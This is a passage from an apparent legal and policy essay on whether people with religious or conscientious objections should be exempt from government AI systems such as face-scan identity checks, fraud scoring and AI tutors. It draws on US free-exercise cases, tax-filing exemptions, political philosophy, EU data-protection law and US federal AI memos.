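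In *Yoder*, Burger asked what Wisconsin would lose by excusing the Amish children in the case, but in *Lee* he asked what would happen if everyone with a comparable objection sought an exemption. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that excusing the Amish alone would probably save the government money, since they would also give up their benefits. Congress extended the exemption to employers like Lee in 1988. The state's chances against an objector to AI may depend on which of Burger's two questions a judge asks.

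A welfare agency that checks identities by face scan would want a court to ask the question from *Lee*. The agency serves people of every faith, and it would argue that a fraud check is of little use if anyone can avoid it by professing a belief. But nothing replaces the tax money that an objector withholds, whereas a claimant who refuses the scan can still prove her identity by showing documents to a clerk. In this respect her request is more like the one in *Yoder*, where the Amish met the state's goals by other means, although unlike the Amish she needs the government to provide the alternative.

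A program that scores claims for fraud is closer to the tax system. It ranks claims so that a limited number of investigators can open the most suspicious ones. If an investigator has to read an objector's file by hand, some higher-ranked claim has to wait. This would matter little for a few files, but thousands would defeat the purpose of the program. But Burger's point about choice is much less persuasive here. Lee could have farmed without employees, while a person who needs benefits to pay the rent has not chosen to enter the system in the same sense.

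A dispute in Minnesota shows how a rule about technology can exclude a religious group without mentioning it. First Liberty (2026), a legal group that also represents the Amish in *Miller*, says Mille Lacs County moved its building permit applications entirely online in 2022 and refused for several months to accommodate the Amish. The county then brought back paper forms but charged $50 for them, a fee that fell almost entirely on the Amish. Under *Smith*, the county could argue that its online system was the same for everyone. But because it went back to accepting paper, it would struggle to argue, as the government did in *Lee*, that the system could not work with exceptions. The fee also raises doubt about whether the county treated the Amish neutrally.

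### Amish schools and the vaccine rule

*Miller* is the most important recent test of how far *Yoder* extends beyond teaching. Until 2019, New York let families with sincere religious objections send unvaccinated children to school. After the country's worst measles outbreak in more than 25 years, the legislature repealed that exemption but kept the medical one. The vaccination requirement also covers private and religious schools.

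State officials audited three Amish schools in late 2021 and found that they had admitted pupils without proof of vaccination. The fines came to $118,000, of which Dygert Road School owed $52,000, Twin Mountain $46,000 and Shady Lane $20,000. The law allows up to $2,000 per violation, and the health department counts each day an unvaccinated pupil attends as a separate violation. The fines could have been much higher, because for the two larger ones the department assumed that each pupil had attended unlawfully for only one day.

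The Amish plaintiffs said their faith requires a self-reliant life apart from the modern world, and they also objected to what they saw as a link between vaccines and abortion. They could have complied by teaching their children at home, but they said that learning in a group is vital to an Amish child's spiritual development, and that the fines would close their schools. They complained that New York was threatening to force their children out of Amish schools, which was almost the reverse of Jonas Yoder's complaint that Wisconsin was trying to keep Amish children in public school.

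The Amish in *Miller v. McDonald* lost in the trial court in 2024 and on appeal in March 2025. On December 8, 2025, the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and told it to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud*, without explaining what *Mahmoud* changed. The Amish had also asked whether *Smith* should be reconsidered, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, but the order did not address that question.

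Supporters of religious exemptions had reason to be encouraged. Rothschild (2026) pointed out in *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal* that the Court had never before set aside a ruling that upheld a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions. (A GVR is an order in which the Court grants review, vacates the judgment and remands the case.) For more than a century, judges had used vaccination as their standard example of a duty that religion does not excuse. Rothschild argued that the order made sense only if *Mahmoud* extended beyond the curriculum. He reasoned that parents can hardly teach a child that refusing vaccines is a religious duty while having that child vaccinated.

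### A heavier burden and a different kind of burden

On June 30, 2026, the Second Circuit ruled for New York again. The court accepted that *Yoder* protects people other than the Amish and covers more than school attendance. It also assumed that the vaccine rule burdened the plaintiffs' religion, perhaps seriously. But *Mahmoud* requires strict scrutiny only for a burden "of the same character" as the one in *Yoder*, and the court concluded that this one was different because New York was setting a health condition for attending school in person. The state was not telling children what to believe, teaching them anything contrary to their parents' faith, or having school staff take over their religious upbringing.

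The Amish had argued that their burden must qualify because it was greater than the one in *Mahmoud*. They said a vaccination can't be undone, whereas parents can counter a storybook's message at home. The judges rejected this argument because "a greater burden in degree is not necessarily the same burden in kind." They gave the example of a heavy fine, which may hurt a person more than a short stay in jail but is still not a form of imprisonment.

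That reasoning also let them distinguish *Mirabelli*, the case about California schools that hid children's gender transitions from their parents. They agreed that *Mirabelli* extends *Mahmoud* beyond the curriculum. But they said California's schools had displaced parents in a matter central to a child's upbringing, while New York was not hiding anything or taking over any part of the parents' role.

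Distinguishing burdens by kind instead of degree is sound as far as it goes, since Alito wrote about the character of a burden and not its weight. It is harder to say whether the judges identified the kind correctly. Alito's test also covers a real threat to the religious *practices* that parents want to pass on, and for some Amish families refusing vaccines is one of those practices. The Second Circuit looked mainly at what children are taught and by whom. That approach suits religions that parents pass on mostly through instruction, but it gives less protection to a community like the Amish, whose children learn their religion largely by living it.

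Once the judges had ruled out *Yoder*, the ordinary rule applied, and the Amish conceded that the vaccine requirement passes rational basis review. They argued instead that the medical exemption kept the requirement from being generally applicable. The judges disagreed, because excusing a child whom a vaccine would harm serves the same goal of protecting health. The Amish being few and living apart did not help their case either. The closeness of Amish life, which had helped the fathers in *Yoder*, counted against the schools because nearly all their pupils are unvaccinated, and New York feared exactly that kind of school after the outbreak.

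### The girl who studied at home

The Second Circuit relied partly on *Perry v. Marteney*, an April 2026 decision by the Fourth Circuit. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote that West Virginia's vaccination law was "not remotely" like the burdens in *Yoder* and *Mahmoud*. He called it a public health measure and "not an instrument of ideological indoctrination", and noted that it did not require schools to praise vaccines. He also reasoned that neither earlier case had involved the need for some people to protect the health of everyone.

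The facts of *Perry* make the second reason look weak. Krystle and Anthony Perry's daughter attended a free public school entirely online from home. Officials removed her after about 16 months, when they learned she was not fully vaccinated, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *West Virginia Family Asks Supreme Court to Hear Vaccine Exemption Case* (2026), which takes the family's side. West Virginia does not require vaccination for children taught at home by their parents. But her father has a disability that prevents him from teaching her, and her mother is the family's only earner.

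Judge Paul Niemeyer argued in dissent that a pupil who studies online endangers public health no more than the homeschooled children whom the law does not require to be vaccinated. That is persuasive on these facts, since a girl studying at home can't give measles to a classmate. But objecting that the state treats other families better than the Perrys is different from arguing that vaccination interferes with a religious upbringing as high school did in *Yoder*. The Supreme Court could therefore adopt his view and rule for the Perrys without disturbing the distinction between degree and kind.

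His point would help some people who object to AI. Suppose a benefits office requires face scans because impostors have been filing claims online. The rule may be sensible in general, but the reason for it hardly applies to a woman who comes to the counter in person, with her passport, to see a caseworker who has known her for years. Her position would be much like that of the Perrys' daughter.

### Waiting for the Supreme Court

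Curtis (2026) reported in October, in *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines*, that the Amish had asked the Supreme Court to step in again. In early December the justices had not decided whether to hear the case. They were expected to decide within weeks, according to Inquisitr's *Supreme Court denies James Childs' request for religious exemption* (2026), which cites USA Today. The Perrys filed their own petition in September.

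The Court has recently refused two parents who wanted religious exemptions from vaccine laws while their cases continued. In September it denied a New York mother's request in a single line (Mark, 2026, *Supreme Court declines Catholic mother's bid for son's vaccine exemption in N.Y*). On December 3 it refused James Childs, a Maine father whose son could not start eighth grade, though Justices Alito and Gorsuch would have ruled for him (NPR, 2026, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*).

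These refusals mildly favor the states but do not settle the law. Both parents sought emergency relief, and Rothschild notes that Justices Barrett and Kavanaugh have been reluctant to use emergency orders in vaccine cases to preview how they would rule after full argument. The Court needs only four votes to hear *Miller*. If it reversed the Second Circuit, a government lawyer could no longer safely assume that *Yoder* applies only to systems that teach or advise.

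### Scanners, fraud checks and tutors

For now, the state would win many disputes about AI under this distinction. Suppose a high school installs a gate that uses AI to detect weapons, and a family believes it is a sin to let a machine examine a child's body. The parents may consider this far worse than anything in a storybook. But the gate doesn't teach their son anything, and it is a safety condition for entering the building, much like the vaccine rule. A court that followed *Miller* would apply *Smith*, and the school would only have to show that the gate is a reasonable way to keep weapons out.

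A fraud check is even less like *Yoder*, since it involves no teaching and usually no child. An AI tutor that answers moral questions is much closer to the storybooks, and a school district could not rely much on *Miller* to defend it. Of the two, only an objection to the tutor could be expected to receive strict scrutiny, even if a family that objects to the fraud check feels more violated.

Both reasons that Wilkinson gave in *Perry* apply to a weapons gate, which teaches nothing and protects other people. Face recognition used only to speed up a school lunch line doesn't teach either, so under the Second Circuit's reasoning a family with a religious objection would probably still lose. But the reason about protecting others does not apply, because letting their son give his name to the cashier would endanger nobody. It would also cost almost nothing. A defender of *Smith* would answer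 that the school can excuse him if it wants to, but that courts should not make it do so. Under that approach, the family would get no exemption if the school refused.

### When one system does both

Objectors can reasonably reply that managing people and forming them are often the same activity. Suppose a school district puts a single program on every pupil's laptop. It teaches mathematics, reports to the teacher when a child's attention wanders, and scans what children type for signs of violence or self-harm. A twelve-year-old boy writes that he hates his brother. The program alerts a counselor, then suggests a breathing exercise and tells him that anger is healthy if he expresses it.

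The district would call this a safety measure. His parents might say that the program has given their son moral guidance that should have come from them or their church. They could also object to the monitoring of his attention. A program that praises a boy all day for staying on task is designed to change his habits, and a religious community that raises children to work without praise may see that as competing with its own way of raising them. Burger accepted a similar argument about the competitive habits that high school encouraged.

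A court could excuse the boy from the program's advice but not from its safety alerts. Wilkinson's opinion suggests this approach. He thought it mattered that West Virginia required vaccination without requiring schools to promote it, which implies that a family might be excused from a lesson promoting vaccines but still have to vaccinate. If the supplier sells the program only as a whole, the district would have trouble using that as an excuse, because Alito rejected a similar one in *Mahmoud*.

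Dividing the functions would not satisfy every family. The program has to read the boy's message both to check whether he is in danger and to write its reply. His parents could have the replies turned off, but if they also believe a machine should not read their son's private thoughts, *Miller* suggests they would have to accept this.

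## The argument for exemptions written by legislatures

Parents who lose in court can still ask a legislature to excuse them, and some of the losing sides in older cases won exemptions this way. A year after *Smith*, Oregon changed its law to protect religious use of peyote, and Congress protected it for Native Americans nationwide in 1994. Amish employers got their tax exemption six years after Edwin Lee lost.

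On this view, elected legislatures should decide who may decline which AI systems. A court can rule only on the dispute before it, and it cannot set up a new service or hire anyone to run it. A legislature can question the agency and the objectors, limit an exemption to one system, attach conditions, and pay for a clerk to do the work in place of the AI system.

### The Social Security bargain

The best-known model is the exemption from Social Security taxes that Congress wrote in 1965 with the Amish in mind. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Members of certain religious groups opposed to insurance* limits the exemption to members of a recognized religious sect who follow its established teachings. Those teachings must make them conscientiously opposed to accepting public or private insurance benefits for old age, disability, death or medical care. Applicants must also give up all Social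 Security and Medicare benefits.

Other conditions, quoted in a court ruling on the legal research site Cetient, apply to the sect itself. A federal official must find that the sect has, for a substantial time, provided for its dependent members in a way that is reasonable given how they generally live. The sect must also have existed continuously since December 31, 1950.

The exemption is fair to everyone else because those who claim it give up the benefits. An Amish carpenter who makes no contributions receives no pension, and his community looks after him when he is old. The waiver also discourages false claims, since most people want a pension. It wouldn't deter a well-paid young consultant who thought he could invest the money better, but he would also have to join a sect that has supported its own members for decades.

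The 1988 extension to employers follows the same logic. The US Code's *Exemption for employers and their employees* (2021) requires both the employer and the employee to belong to such a sect and have approved applications, so an Amish baker who hires a Methodist still owes tax on the Methodist's wages. This requirement addresses Chief Justice Burger's concern in *United States v. Lee* that excusing an Amish employer would impose his religion on his workers.

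The carpenter can give up the benefit in exchange for an exemption with a clear conscience because he objects to the benefit itself. That exchange would not help a woman who needs unemployment benefits and objects only to the face scan required to get them. If the legislature made her waive the benefits, the exemption would leave her no better off than refusing the scan. The legislature would have to ask something else of her, such as a trip to the office or a longer wait.

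### Filing taxes on paper

Exemptions from compulsory digital filing are a closer model for AI exemptions, because the objector must still report her income and pay her tax, and is excused only from filing digitally.

Britain began requiring some businesses to file value added tax (VAT) returns online in 2010 and all of them in 2012. It excused practicing members of a religious society whose beliefs are "incompatible with the use of electronic communications". Graham and Abigail Blackburn, beekeepers in Cornwall, sought this exemption. They are Seventh-day Adventists who shun computers, television and mobile phones as a corrupting influence. Their church urges members to be selective about modern media but does not forbid computers, and it runs its own website, as the legal blog Law & Religion UK noted. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, decided that the couple were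 following a personal preference and refused to exempt them.

In the First-tier Tribunal's *Blackburn and Another (t/a Cornish Moorland Honey)* (2013), Judge Barbara Mosedale agreed with HMRC that the exemption, in its ordinary meaning, depended on the beliefs of the society, and the Adventist church had no belief against computers. The Blackburns still won, because British judges must read legislation compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights if they can. Mosedale found that compulsory online filing restricted the couple's right to practice their religion. Using a library computer or paying an agent to file would have troubled their consciences just as much, and leaving the VAT system would have cost them refunds on things like honey jars. HMRC did not try to justify the restriction, so she gave the exemption a "strained" reading that covered the couple.

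*Blackburn* is awkward for people who want legislatures to have the last word on exemptions. The drafters had excused members of religious societies with a shared objection, and a judge extended the exemption to two people acting on their own reading of the Bible. Still, the extension has been modest. Two later objectors lost, according to Law & Religion UK's *Religious objections to online filing*. One of them, Matthew Oxenham, ran boat trips from a harbor in Devon and objected to the internet largely because of the energy it uses, but he advertised on a website and let agents file other returns online. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Exmoor Coast Boat Cruises Ltd v Revenue & Customs* (2014), Mosedale held that filing one more return online would not stop him from practicing his beliefs, which already allowed him to use the internet when his business needed it.

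Britain has kept the religious exemption in Making Tax Digital, its newer system of digital records and quarterly updates. Since April 2026 the system has covered many self-employed people and landlords with incomes above £50,000. The accountants' institute ICAEW quotes legislation that again refers to the beliefs of a religious society. HMRC's *Find out if you can get an exemption from Making Tax Digital* adds that the person must not use a computer, tablet or smartphone for business or personal purposes. People who qualify must still file an ordinary tax return. The exemption also covers people who can't reasonably use the software because of age, disability or where they live, but not those who merely find it unfamiliar or expensive.

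The U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has tried two tests. The first, in *Administrative Exemptions to the Specified Tax Return Preparer Electronic Filing Requirement* (2011), excuses paid tax preparers who belong to a recognized religious group that is conscientiously opposed to its members using electronic technology. The group must have existed continuously since December 31, 1950, the date Congress chose for the Social Security exemption. Preparers don't have to apply, but if the IRS asks, they must prove that they qualify.

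The IRS took a more generous approach when it extended compulsory electronic filing to much smaller businesses. Until 2024, a business could file up to 249 information returns a year on paper (forms that report payments such as a contractor's fees). The new limit is nine. Commenters warned that the change would affect many small business owners whose religions forbid internet access. In response, *Electronic-Filing Requirements for Specified Returns and Other Documents* (2023) exempts any filer whose religious beliefs conflict with using the technology. The filer doesn't have to belong to any religious group, old or new.

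Claiming this exemption is easy. A partnership prints "Religious Exemption" at the top of its paper return, according to Tax Notes, a tax publication. The IRS's *Religious Exemption* (2025) instructs clerks to record the claim and includes no step for examining the filer's beliefs. The IRS can accept claims this readily because someone who files on paper owes the same tax. A benefits office would have more reason to worry about an exemption from an identity check, since an impostor could use it to avoid detection.

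Tax officials did much of the drafting of these exemptions, using limited powers that lawmakers had delegated to them. In 2019, Congress required tax-exempt organizations to file electronically and provided for no waivers, so the IRS concluded that it could not add a religious one. But the IRS noted that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act, an older and much broader statute, might still excuse a filer.

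### Statutes that cover every religion

Congress passed the Religious Freedom Restoration Act (RFRA) in 1993 to restore the strict test that the Supreme Court had abandoned in *Smith*. Under RFRA, the government may not substantially burden a person's religious exercise, even through a rule that applies to everyone, unless it proves that the burden on that person is the least restrictive means of furthering a compelling interest.

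In 1997 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not impose RFRA on the states, so the act now binds only the federal government. More than half the states have passed their own versions. Pennsylvania has one, but New York, where the Amish lost their vaccine case, does not. In 2000 Congress passed the Religious Land Use and Institutionalized Persons Act, which applies the same test to state and local land-use rules and to restrictions on people held in prisons and similar institutions.

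An objector's rights can therefore depend on which government runs the AI system. Someone who refused a face scan at a federal Social Security office could invoke RFRA. At a state unemployment office she would need a state version, and some states have none. A state prisoner who refused a scan at the dining hall could use the 2000 act. In each case, the objector would still have to show that the scan substantially burdened their religion.

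RFRA is in tension with the argument for leaving exemptions to legislatures. Congress wrote the test, but judges apply it to each objector, which Justice Scalia wanted to keep them from doing. Still, a general statute can protect people no legislator thought of. This is an advantage with AI, because an agency can buy a new system at any time, while a legislature may take years to write an exemption from it.

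### Septic tanks in Minnesota

A dispute over household wastewater shows how demanding the test can be. The Swartzentruber Amish, who are among the most traditional Amish, used to let their gray water, the water from washing and laundry, run onto the ground. In 2013 Fillmore County, Minnesota, began requiring most homes to have a septic system for it. The Amish wrote that their religion forbade the technology and asked for an exemption. The state pollution agency responded with an enforcement action against 23 families.

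Amos Mast and three other Amish men sued in 2017, relying mainly on the 2000 act. They offered to drain their gray water into large earthen basins filled with wood chips, which would filter it. The county asked the court to order the Amish out of their homes if they did not install septic systems within six months. The trial judge found that the requirement substantially burdened their sincere beliefs but still ruled that they had to install the systems, and the state's appeals court agreed.

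In July 2021 the US Supreme Court's *Amos Mast, et al. v. Fillmore County, Minnesota, et al* (2021) set that ruling aside and sent the case back, giving no reasons beyond a reference to a recent decision about foster care. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing only for himself, thought the county had wrongly relied on its general interest in sanitation, when it needed a compelling reason to refuse an exception to these families in particular. Montana, Wyoming and other states allowed the wood-chip basins. The county objected that there was no evidence of one working properly in Minnesota, but Gorsuch wrote that "It is the government's burden to show this alternative won't work". He also wanted proof that these particular farms lacked suitable sites and that the basins would be too much work to maintain there, both of which the lower courts had assumed.

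The trial judge ruled for the county again, but the Minnesota Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Amos Mast, et al. vs. County of Fillmore* (2023). The court accepted that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the county's water but found too little evidence that these men's gray water threatened it. Nobody had tested the gray water. The county's figure of 100 gallons per household per day was a compromise estimate, and the trial judge had put the number of objecting households somewhere between 36 and 148. Because the government had failed to show a compelling interest in burdening these men, the court did not have to decide whether septic tanks were the least restrictive means, though it expressed doubts about that in a footnote.

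Suppose a federal benefits office requires a face scan, and a claimant offers to bring her passport to the counter instead. If a judge followed Gorsuch's approach, the office would need evidence that a clerk could not reliably identify her from the passport. National statistics on identity fraud would not be enough. The office might find a fraud-scoring program easier to defend if it could show that the program catches patterns across thousands of claims that nobody would notice by reading one file.

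The Amish had built their own basins, whereas the claimant needs the office to provide a clerk. Congress anticipated part of this problem in the 2000 act, under which a government may have to spend money on its own operations to avoid burdening someone's religion.

### A draft exemption from a face scan

A legislature could avoid some of this litigation by writing an exemption from one system. Take a state unemployment office that matches each claimant's face to the photograph on her driver's license before it pays her. A bill might provide that:

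1. The exemption covers the face match that confirms a claimant's identity for unemployment benefits, and no other system.
2. Any claimant may use it if her religious beliefs forbid her to submit to face recognition, whether or not she belongs to a religious group.
3. She claims it in a signed statement, on paper or at the counter, and faces the usual penalty for lying on a benefit claim.
4. She does not choose to use face recognition elsewhere, for example to unlock her phone.
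5. She proves her identity in person with two official documents. If she can't travel, a member of staff visits her.
6. An employee decides whether the documents are genuine, by the same deadline that applies to other claimants. Her benefit stays the same.
7. The office does not run her photograph through the software later, but it may investigate her claim in other ways.
8. Each year the office publishes the number of exemptions, their cost and any fraud it found among them, and the legislature funds the extra staff.

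Limiting the bill to one system follows the IRS, which generally grants its religious exemption form by form. An exemption from "AI" in general would soon lead to arguments about whether it covered spelling checkers and the software that routes phone calls. But under the narrower bill, a believer who objects to all AI would need a new exemption whenever the office bought another system.

The visit to the office takes the place of the Social Security waiver. A sincere objector will probably accept the inconvenience, and most other people will prefer a scan that takes a few seconds. An impostor might well also prefer the scan to handing forged documents to a clerk.

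HMRC's condition about computers and smartphones suits a religion that rejects digital technology altogether. If legislators copied it for face scans, they would exclude a woman who sends text messages but believes that a machine should not read her face. Under the draft, the only test is whether she lives by the belief she claims.

If a clerk copies the claimant's license after she leaves the counter and the software matches the photograph that evening, her trip to the office has achieved very little. HMRC's lawyer argued similarly in Oxenham's case that somebody would have entered even a paper return electronically. Some objectors care only about what they do themselves and would not mind, but others believe that the scan is wrong whoever performs it, and the draft protects both groups.

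### Old religions and new ones

The draft has no founding date because such dates favor established religions. The taxpayers in the ruling on Cetient were Christians who belonged to no recognized sect. The court held that they did not qualify for the Social Security exemption, "however sincere they may be in their beliefs". They argued that the exemption was unconstitutional, an argument federal appeals courts have rejected in other cases. Still, the taxpayers understandably felt wronged, since two people can hold the same belief with equal conviction and only the one in the older church is excused.

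Defenders of the date reply that it has a practical purpose. The government exempts a young carpenter from a pension system because it expects his community to support him when he is 80. Unlike a church that opened last year, a sect that has cared for its elderly since before 1950 has given good evidence that it will do so. If the new church closed, its members would need help from a system they had never paid into.

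That is a good reason for the cutoff date in the Social Security exemption, but a poor reason to put one in an exemption from AI. A claimant who shows her passport to a clerk does not need any support from her church. The IRS seems to have recognized the difference, since in 2011 it required a group to have a long history, but it dropped that requirement for the businesses it exempted in 2023. A cutoff date would also exclude any religion that forms in response to AI, however serious its members are.

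Removing the date would not make the process fair to every religion. Legislators and officials mostly hear from groups that are large or organized enough to reach them. Speakers in the British parliamentary debate on digital filing mentioned the Plymouth Brethren, an established Protestant movement, rather than anyone like the Blackburns. A group that wins an exemption can also lose it later, as religious families in New York did over vaccines. A believer with few allies would be safer if a general statute like RFRA also protected her, even though she would have to go back to court to use it.

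## The argument that everyone should be able to choose a human

Even a carefully written religious exemption will exclude some people whose objections are equally serious. Suppose two women refuse the same face scan at an unemployment office. One belongs to a church that forbids its members to let a machine read their faces. The other has no religion, but her parents grew up under a secret police force that kept files on everybody, and she has always refused to help a government track people by their bodies. The office sends the first woman to a clerk, who checks her passport and approves her payment, but tells the second that she must accept the scan or go without the money.

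Chief Justice Burger would have classed the second woman's objection with Thoreau's, as philosophical rather than religious, so the Free Exercise Clause doesn't help her. But a legislature or an agency can be more generous than the Constitution requires. Either woman would betray a conviction she has lived by if she used the AI system, both need the money, and the same clerk could serve either of them in ten minutes. Supporters of a general opt-out conclude that the office should offer the clerk to anyone who asks, without requiring a reason.

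A general opt-out also has the practical advantage that a clerk only has to check a passport, not judge anybody's beliefs. Justice White conceded in *Yoder* that religious exemptions lead officials to examine what a faith demands, and British tax officials did this with the faith of the Blackburns, the beekeepers who would not file online.

### Barry's dilemma

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued against special exemptions in *Culture and Equality* (2001). He thought a rule with an exemption is usually a mistake, because either the reasons for the rule are good enough that it should bind everyone, or the reasons for the exemption are good enough that the rule probably shouldn't exist, at least in that form.

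One of Barry's examples was the British law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, from which Parliament exempted turban-wearing Sikhs in 1976. Barry argued that if the danger to riders justifies the law, it should apply to Sikhs too, because they are as vulnerable to head injuries as anyone else. If riders should be free to take the risk, everyone should be allowed to ride without a helmet. He accepted that an exemption might sometimes be prudent, but he thought that principle rarely required one.

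The unemployment office faces the same choice. If only a scan can stop impostors, the churchgoer has to accept it too. But if a clerk can stop them by checking passports, the office never needed to require anyone to be scanned. It should have required claimants to prove who they are and let them choose how.

The dilemma does not always hold, because some rules work well as long as most people follow them. Suppose the office pays 1,000 claimants a day and a clerk can check 40 passports in that time. If 20 people refuse the scan, one clerk can see them all by lunchtime. If 400 refuse, the office needs ten clerks and gains much less from the software. Requiring the scan can therefore be sensible for most people even though the office can excuse a few.

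Barry's supporters would reply that a limited number of places at the counter doesn't show that believers should get them. The office could rely on inconvenience to limit demand, since most people will choose a scan of a few seconds over a bus ride and a queue. That seems right for many services, although a queue favors people with free time over a mother with two jobs.

### Three defenses of exemptions

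Will Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, argued in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that the rules are rarely neutral. A state that closes its offices on Sundays has already arranged its week around Christians, so an exemption for others can restore equality instead of granting a privilege. An exemption from an identity check that requires a smartphone and a bare head may do the same. Barry replied that nearly every law burdens some people more than others, and that this alone doesn't make it unfair. Kymlicka's argument also applies well beyond religion here, because requiring a smartphone disadvantages many old and poor people too.

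William Galston, an American political theorist who defends the result in *Yoder*, starts from "expressive liberty," which people have when others don't stop them from living by their deepest beliefs about what gives life value. He argues that the state should tolerate many ways of life it would not recommend. This is a strong reason to excuse the churchgoer, and the other woman too, since the definition doesn't require a belief to be religious.

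Cécile Laborde's *Liberalism's Religion* (2017) defends exemptions without giving religion special status. She asks whether a rule forces someone to act against a commitment central to their integrity, meaning their ability to live as they think they ought to. If it does, and the burden is out of proportion to what the rule achieves, they may deserve an exemption. David Durman, the humanist at the University of Kentucky, would have a good claim on this test, but someone who just finds face scans annoying would not.

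Laborde has the best answer to Barry, since she treats the two women alike without excusing everyone. But somebody has to tell a commitment from an annoyance, which brings back the questioning that a general opt-out avoids. The choice between her approach and a general opt-out should probably depend on how scarce the human alternative is. An office whose staff can easily check passports should do it for anyone who asks. A school district with one spare teacher and 30 families who want that teacher has to choose among them, and a test of conscience that covers secular families is fairer than a test of church membership.

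### European rights to a human

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of benefits would. They don't have to give a reason, religious or otherwise.

The exceptions are wide. An organization may decide by software alone if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards. A welfare ministry would rely on the last exception. A parliament can pass a statute allowing software to decide claims, and a claimant who objects then has the statute's safeguards instead of a right to refuse.

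The word "solely" limits the right further, because an agency can avoid the article by having an employee make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The same argument might apply to a fraud score that caseworkers almost always follow.

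Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organizations there may now make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person, let her challenge the decision, and provide human intervention when she asks for it. Stricter rules remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, including data about religious beliefs and biometric data that identifies someone. For most decisions, a British claimant is therefore entitled to human intervention only after the software has decided.

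The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by an organization's decision, if the decision rests on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used to assess eligibility for public benefits. They can ask what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An explanation may help a claimant appeal, but it doesn't address the objection of the woman who opposes the scan itself, because she already understands what it does.

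These rights apply to decisions, so they are poorly suited to some of the systems people most want to decline. An AI tutor that explains fractions to a child makes no legally significant decisions about her. Her parents could use Article 22 against software that refused her a school place, but they could hardly use it against the tutor.

### The American opt-out that lasted four months

For a short time, US federal policy came closer to what supporters of this position want. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo that set minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights. It required agencies to let people choose a human alternative to the AI system wherever practicable, without having to give a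 reason. The option had to be prominent and easy to use. According to Axios' *White House releases AI guidance for agencies* (2024), the White House gave the example of a traveler who declines face recognition at airport security.

The idea came from the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 2022 white paper that listed human alternatives among its five principles. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace much of the memo's wording to it. (Sorelle Friedler helped write the blueprint and contributed to the memo.)

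Even this opt-out had large gaps. Agencies didn't have to offer it for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, to deal with cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct criminal investigations. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive it by showing that the human alternative would be less fair or that the opt-out would impose undue hardship on the agency. So a claimant might be able to avoid a chatbot that handled her application, but not a fraud score. According to the memo, other federal guidance might still require an opt-out from biometric identity checks.

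Agencies had to comply by December 1, 2024. On April 3, 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced the memo and dropped the general opt-out. The new memo includes an opt-out only for pilot programs, which are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are small and temporary. People who might interact with the AI in a pilot should be able to opt in or out "when possible", so a claimant may have more choice about a pilot than about the finished system.

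The rules on human review changed much less. In 2024 agencies had to provide timely human consideration, where practicable, to people who wanted to contest the AI's negative effects on them. In 2025 they had to ensure "a timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". The ACLU counted remedies, appeals and human oversight among the safeguards that survived.

But the new memo also dropped a duty to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. Someone who doesn't know that software helped reject her claim may not think to ask for a human to review it. Friedler and Selbst see the removal of both notice and opt-out as a shift from individual rights toward managing risk, although they stress that much of the 2024 memo survived.

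The April 2025 memo is still the governing policy. A later OMB memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), deals with contracts for large language models. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies on how to apply the April memo's safeguards, which cover AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a significant decision. OPM reasoned that the output generally doesn't count as one if an official independently reviews the data and the logic before adopting it, so a decision can easily fall outside the safeguards.

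That is reasonable if the review is real. But according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. A recruiter who reads an AI system's summary and recommendation before meeting an applicant may find it hard to form an independent opinion. As in Europe, involving a person can leave the applicant with fewer rights even though the software still makes much of the decision.

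Waivers are another weakness. In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security adopted a directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) quotes Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, as saying that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He objected that the waivers need no independent review and never expire.

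A memo is a weak foundation for a right because the next administration can withdraw it. It tells agencies what to do, but claimants ordinarily can't sue to enforce it. It also covers only federal agencies, so neither version would have helped a pupil in Lower Merion or a claimant at a state unemployment office. Staff cuts make access to a human harder still to guarantee. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts.

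### The right to an offline life

Voters in Geneva have put a related right in the canton's constitution, where a government can't easily withdraw it. The amendment passed in June 2023 with 94.21% of the vote, according to *Announcing Edgelands' Intercity Digital Pop-up Dialogue* (Zermatten, 2024). The new Article 21A gives everyone a right to "digital integrity", which includes protection against misuse of personal data, a right to be forgotten, and "le droit à une vie hors ligne", the right to an offline life (Grand Council of Geneva, *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève*, 2022).

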